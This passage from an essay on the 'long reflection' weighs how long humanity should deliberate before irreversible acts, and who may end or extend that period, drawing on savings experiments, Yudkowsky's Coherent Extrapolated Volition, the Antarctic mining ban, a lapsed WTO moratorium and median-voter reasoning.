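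These customers give better evidence of a considered wish than people who tell an interviewer that they ought to save more, because they gave up access to their own money. The 72% who didn't open the account are hard to interpret, since some may not have been impatient and others may have been impatient and content to be so. A few of those who accepted may have been hiding money from relatives. Still, the experiment shows that a sizeable minority reject some of their own impatience, at least about money.

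People also disapprove of their own delays. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) let professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology choose their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty for lateness. The students could have kept the most freedom by making all three due on the last day, but only about a quarter did. The others set at least one earlier deadline, preferring to be forced to finish. Someone who has been meaning to settle her views on animals for fifteen years may likewise want a deadline for her moral reflection. An anti-realist who discounts impatience that people regret should also discount delay that they regret.

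The meta-preference should not always take priority. Many people wish they were more patient because they admire patient people, but they would resent anyone who took the wish literally and made them wait. A 70-year-old who wants a cure for her husband's dementia this year may feel a little selfish when a philosopher mentions people not yet born. If she thinks it over and still wants the cure this year, her impatience is as considered as anyone's patience. Her regret about being impatient should count only if she would still feel it once she clearly understood what patience would deprive her of.

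Many people have probably never asked themselves whether they approve of their own impatience. They may have no definite preference about it, in which case their impatience is the only guide to how much deliberation they want. Their impatience isn't a mistake just because they haven't examined it.

The amount of impatience a person disowns can matter as much as whether she disowns any. Suppose she discounts the future by 10% a year but wishes she discounted it by only 1%. If we count only the impatience she accepts, then in the illustrative model of when to stop, she should reflect for about two decades instead of not at all. Her wishes would support thousands of years of reflection only if she wanted a discount rate far below 0.1%. Someone who is sure that a death in a hundred years is as bad as a death today may want a rate that low. The Filipino savers, by contrast, only wanted to keep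 themselves from spending their savings before Christmas or the start of the school year.

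## Who may end or extend a period of reflection

The savers in the Philippines chose a date or a goal, and the bank held them to it. A society that began a period of reflection would have no outside party to hold it to its choice. Suppose people agree this year to deliberate for ten years before anyone sends probes to other galaxies. By year ten they will have new opinions, including opinions about how long to deliberate. If the period is extended to ninety years, nearly everyone who made the agreement will be dead before it ends.

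This is awkward for an anti-realist, who bases the length on people's present wishes, because the present keeps moving.

### Deciding once or stage by stage

One answer is that people's initial wishes fix the whole length. If the founders fear that tiredness, propaganda or habit will change people's minds for the worse, they have a reason to commit themselves in advance, as the savers did. But they would be choosing the length when they knew least about what reflection could offer. A saver also ties up only her own money, whereas founders who chose a thousand years would bind more than thirty generations who never agreed to it. Even with a short fixed length, people might discover in year nine that the probes were a terrible idea, and the founders' wishes would still count in favour of launching them in year ten.

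The alternative is for the founders to authorise only a first stage, and for the people alive at the end of each stage to decide whether to begin another. Most of us treat our own deadlines this way. If the woman gives herself a year to decide whether to have a child and learns something important in the last month, she can take longer without wronging her earlier self.

But a series of short stages can add up to a very long reflection that nobody asked for. Suppose people only ever want ten more years. After a hundred stages, a thousand years have passed. This can happen even if people often disagree about going on. If each ten-year stage has a 90% chance of leading to another, the reflection will last 100 years on average, with about one chance in 34,000 of reaching a thousand. If the chance is 99%, it will last a thousand years on average. The founders could hardly know which chance was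 right, since it depends on how reflection affects people they will never meet.

Whether the founders authorised those thousand years depends on what they expected. A mother who leaves her house to her daughter accepts that the daughter may sell it. Similarly, if the founders understood that their successors might continue for a very long time, and wanted them to be free to, their wishes support the full thousand years. If they assumed the reflection would end within a few decades, and would otherwise have refused to start it, their wishes support only the early stages. Later generations could still continue on their own authority, but they couldn't claim to be carrying out the founders' wishes. People deciding today whether to begin a ten-year reflection should therefore ask how long it is likely to last.

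### How far to extrapolate a person's wishes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI, faced a similar problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted to say what a superintelligent AI should do without writing his own moral principles into it. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's terms Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B.

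The further the AI extrapolates, the less the imagined Fred resembles the real one. Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far to trust the result. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. If the distance is short, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation; if it is medium, he would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious; if it is long, he would find the wish incomprehensible. *Spread* is how unpredictable the wish is. *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't.

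We can apply these measures to the wish to reflect. Suppose Fred now wants ten years of reflection, and would ask for two more if he heard that an important study of animal pain will finish in year twelve. That extension is a short distance from his present wishes, which plainly support it. If he would want another century only after thirty years of study, the distance is medium. If people in the year 7000 want five thousand more years for reasons he could never follow, the distance is long, and he has little reason to think of their wish as his own. His wish has a wide spread if he would favour stopping or continuing depending on which books he happened to read first. It is muddled if he would want to end any reflection under way and start a new one as soon as it ended.

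Yudkowsky thought our distant selves should find it easier to stop us than to direct us. If there were an 80% chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, he thought this might be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This seems to favour a long wait, since a distant self who objects to launching the probes is only asking us not to act. But Yudkowsky also thought that a warning should need more agreement the more it would rule out. Fairly weak agreement might be enough to postpone one design of probe, but a thousand-year ban on every radical technology would need much stronger agreement, because it would rule out a great many possible futures.

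Yudkowsky also describes something close to authorisation by stages. We can ask what Fred would consider wise if he knew more, then ask that wiser Fred what *he* considers wise, keeping track of how far we have moved from the original Fred. Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world to a volition he didn't understand, but he would want a reason that he did understand. A society could adopt a similar check by requiring people to ask, before extending the reflection, whether the founders could have been brought to agree. This would rule out some extensions, but it would become less reliable over time. People in year 900 would be guessing what founders long dead might have learned to accept, and they would be tempted to guess in their own favour.

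In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, the AI extrapolates the wishes of people who currently exist. However far it extrapolates, it starts from those people's wishes. In a real period of reflection, their descendants would gradually replace them.

Giving the founders a permanent veto would be no better. Yudkowsky thinks that if Americans of 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether to end slavery if it led there. He does consider a "Last Judge" who would look at what the AI was about to do and answer yes or no. He would also let the programmers halt the AI, but not keep adjusting it to get conclusions they liked.

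Ending a period of reflection allows people to do the irreversible things they had postponed. If the founders kept the power to end it whenever they disliked its direction, using that power could lead to the launch of the probes. An off switch makes sense for an AI that hasn't yet acted, by contrast, because turning the AI off leaves humanity where it was.

### A pause that people come to prefer

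Hanson fears that people would come to see a long pause as ideal. He adds that if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to do so, and the pause might go on forever.

The first part of this is plausible. For most of history, people lived in societies that changed little within a lifetime, and many of them thought this was how things ought to be. Habit could also have a large effect even if it worked slowly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the reflection will end after its first stage, and that the chance halves each time people renew it, to 25%, then 12.5%, and so on. The chance that it will never end is then about 29%.

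A veto could have the same effect without any change in people's attitudes. Suppose all 193 members of the United Nations must agree to end the pause, and they vote every ten years. If each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimity at any one vote is about one in 20,000, and the average wait is about 200,000 years. Real governments influence one another and make deals, so this exaggerates the problem, but a unanimity rule can still block a widely supported proposal for a very long time.

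It's less clear that an anti-realist can call an endless pause a mistake. If people in year 500 of the pause love their quiet world, they are getting what they want. People today can object that it isn't what *they* want, because they hoped humanity would eventually do something with what it learned. They can also object to the way the preference arose. Someone who has never been allowed to travel may be happy at home without having thought much about it. But the same objection applies to people who grow up amid constant change, since they often come to like it.

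Hanson's worry is best understood as a warning about a pause that shapes people's preferences and has rules that make it hard to leave. The founders can't do much about the pause's effect on preferences, but they can choose the rules.

### When to stop

The simplest rule is a fixed term. Yannick Muehlhaeuser, who discusses the alternatives in "Investigating the Long Reflection" (2023), thinks it is almost impossible to foresee how long a reflection should last. A deadline might arrive a year before an important discovery, or fifty years after people had stopped learning anything new. People determined to launch the probes could ignore every argument and wait for the date. The term would also hold only if people ten years into the reflection chose to respect it.

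Another rule is to stop when people agree. Muehlhaeuser thinks the clearest end point is when people become highly confident in one moral view or several compatible ones. Failing that, different groups might keep their own views but find that they could tolerate one another's, and negotiate a common framework.

However, people may never agree. *CEV*, a forum post on Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that the more we extrapolate people's wishes, the harder it becomes to make them cohere. A government that wanted to end the reflection could also get agreement by bad means, such as taking control of the schools or no longer counting the people who disagreed. Yudkowsky insisted that his AI should never force an answer, and that if humanity turned out to want nothing in common, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. But if people still disagree after a century, they will still have to decide what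 to do about the probes.

Muehlhaeuser thinks this may be the most likely outcome, so he wants people to agree on a fallback before they start. They might divide the available resources by some formula, or hand control to whichever coalition wins under a voting system chosen in advance. A fallback would stop the reflection from dragging on, but a group that expected to win the final vote would have little reason to listen to anyone else.

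His most original suggestion is to measure whether people are still changing their minds. The reflection would continue as long as they were responding to new information and to one another's arguments. He would also consider how much new technology people still expected, and whether they had answered key questions, such as those about consciousness. This approach has the advantage of linking the length of the reflection to what it achieves.

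People can stop changing their minds without having thought very hard, so stable views don't show that reflection is finished. The panel surveys of American adults found very little lasting change, which by this measure would mean they had finished reflecting even if they had never begun. People whose values are under-defined might have the opposite problem and keep changing their minds forever without making progress.

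The result would also depend on whether the researchers measured changes in individuals' views or in the population's overall views. If, every decade, 10% of the population came to favour settling other galaxies and another 10% turned against it, overall support would stay the same even though a fifth of the population had changed its mind. If instead no adult ever changed her mind but each new generation thought differently, a survey that followed individuals would show no change, even though the population's views shifted a great deal over time.

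Once people knew the rule, they could also exploit it. Those who wanted more time could keep reporting changes of heart, and those who wanted to launch could refuse to change their minds. Researchers could instead ask whether people were glad of the changes they had made, which is closer to what matters to an anti-realist, but people could lie about that just as easily. The measure might work well as evidence for a decision but would work badly as an automatic trigger.

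### What happens when nobody decides

People could also set a short term and decide at the end whether to renew it. The default if they can't agree would then matter a great deal.

The ban on mining in Antarctica is a real example of a restriction that continues by default. In 1991, the Consultative Parties, the countries that manage Antarctica, adopted the Madrid Protocol, which prohibits all mineral activity there except scientific research. The ban has no time limit, and the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* describes the idea that it lasts 50 years as a common misconception. Until 2048, lifting it would take the unanimous agreement of the Consultative Parties. From 2048, any one of them can call a conference to review the Protocol. A majority of the parties would then have to adopt the change, including three-quarters of those that were Consultative Parties in 1991.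 Three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties would also have to ratify it, including every one of the 1991 group, so each of those countries will still have a veto.

The ban on Antarctic mining continues unless a binding legal regime is in force to decide whether any mining is acceptable, according to the relevant article in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*. The ban therefore stays in place if nobody acts in 2048.

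The article also lets any party leave the Protocol if a change adopted by a conference hasn't come into force within three years. The party must give notice, and its departure takes effect two years later. One country could still block the change, but it couldn't force the others to stay. An exit like this would partly answer Hanson, but it is much riskier for some acts than for others. A country that left the Protocol might damage one part of Antarctica, while one that left a ban on self-replicating probes could end the waiting period for everybody.

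The ban on mining in Antarctica has lasted, but there has been little temptation to break it, because mining there is very expensive. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that a similar rule could restrain people who expected to gain a galaxy.

Disagreement preserves the mining ban on land in Antarctica, but in the surrounding seas it keeps proposed areas from being protected. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, reports that the commission responsible for marine life there, which has 26 member countries plus the European Union, committed itself in 2009 to a system of protected areas but has created only two. In 2026 it failed to agree on a new one for the tenth year in a row.

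Making a restriction lapse unless people renew it has its own dangers, because it can end even when both sides of a dispute want to extend it. This happened at the World Trade Organization in March 2026. Since 1998, its members had regularly renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloads and streaming. According to ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, the United States wanted to make the promise permanent and proposed a five-year extension, while Brazil and Turkey wanted two years. The promise lapsed with no extension. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), which gives the American side, blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members had agreed to. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the promise had still not been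 renewed after a later meeting.

In this case the lapse may do little immediate harm. According to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026), countries are unlikely to start charging duties at once, because doing so would be difficult in practice, and the members can still negotiate a new promise. If a ban on launching probes lapsed in the same way, a single launch before the next meeting would make the negotiations pointless.

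Whether a ban should continue or end when nobody acts depends on which mistake would be worse. Keeping a ban on intergalactic probes ten years longer than necessary would leave hardly anyone alive worse off, while ending it by accident might be impossible to undo, so it would make sense for that ban to continue until people ended it. It would make sense for a ban on a medical technology to end unless people renewed it, because ten unnecessary years would mean the deaths of people who might have lived.

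### Ten years or a thousand

People would also disagree from the start about how long to reflect. Suppose that in a group of a hundred people, eighty want to reflect for ten years before doing anything irreversible and twenty want to reflect for a thousand.

If they vote, ten years wins. Ten is the median, the middle value when everyone's preferred lengths are put in order. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if everyone has a favourite option on a scale and likes options less the further they are from it, no option can beat the median in a majority vote between the two. Taking the average would be much worse, because it would give 208 years, which nobody wants, and people could manipulate it by exaggerating. If one of the twenty asked for a million years, the average would rise to about 10,200.

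The vote doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60%. That could matter here if most of the eighty had picked ten years because it was a round number. But some of them might be waiting for a cure, and feel as strongly as any of the twenty. Nobody could find out just by asking, because everyone would have a reason to claim strong feelings if those counted for more.

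The vote also would not settle the matter for good. If 31 of the eighty changed their minds during the first ten years and nobody switched the other way, a majority of 51 would favor going on.

A veto gives the decision to whoever benefits from the default. If ending the pause requires everyone's agreement, any one of the twenty can make the others wait a thousand years. If continuing it requires everyone's agreement, any one of the eighty can end it in year ten.

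All hundred people want at least the first ten years, so they could start without resolving their dispute. But as the trade talks show, the twenty might refuse a ten-year term because they feared there would never be another, and hold out for a longer one until everyone lost the ten years they agreed on.

The eighty people who want ten years of reflection and the twenty who want a thousand might do better to bargain. Letting some acts go ahead while others wait is more promising than splitting the difference, which would give 505 years. By then all eighty would be dead unless medicine had greatly extended their lives, and the twenty would have had only about half the time they wanted. The eighty may care mostly about medicine and prosperity in their own lifetimes, and the twenty mostly about what happens to other galaxies. Suppose each person divides 100 points between these two kinds of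 decision. The eighty give 95 to the nearby ones and 5 to the distant ones, and the twenty give 10 and 90. The eighty score their points on a decision if people can act on it after ten years, and the twenty score theirs if it waits for a thousand.

| Arrangement | Score for each of the eighty | Score for each of the twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes ahead after 10 years | 100 | 0 |
| Everything waits 1,000 years | 0 | 100 |
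| Nearby acts go ahead after 10 years, distant ones wait 1,000 | 95 | 90 |

The numbers are invented, but the eighty would plausibly lose little under the third arrangement. At Ord's rate, a thousand years of delay loses only about one part in five million of the reachable universe.

The bargain works only if the two groups care about different things, and both may care about superintelligence. It might cure dementia in year eleven, but many supporters of a long reflection want to postpone it more than anything else. The groups could try to compromise, for example by postponing superintelligence but allowing the narrower medical tools that Ord prefers, but people who wanted the faster cure would be giving up something they cared about a great deal.

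The groups could also divide space. Aldred asks whether each person should get a small part of the reachable universe to arrange as they like, and he found hardly any discussion of the idea. The eighty could settle their share after ten years, while the twenty left theirs untouched for a thousand. That would satisfy people who mainly want to avoid making a mistake of their own, but not someone who fears that the eighty will fill their galaxies with suffering. Self-replicating probes might also cross the boundary.

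Any of these bargains would also be hard to enforce. In year eleven, the eighty would have most of what they wanted, while the twenty would have to rely on a promise for another 990 years. Muehlhaeuser points out that groups that expected enforcement to be too strict might break away early, and groups that expected it to be too weak might try to disarm the others first. The twenty could ask for control of the launch sites as a guarantee, but they could then keep the sites after the thousand years ended.

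Even if the guarantee worked perfectly, people who had not made the bargain would inherit it. By year 100, the descendants of the eighty might want to wait and those of the twenty might want to leave. The original hundred can make a fairly reliable deal about their own lifetimes. For the remaining nine centuries, they can choose the default and make it harder or easier to change, but each generation must decide again whether to keep it.
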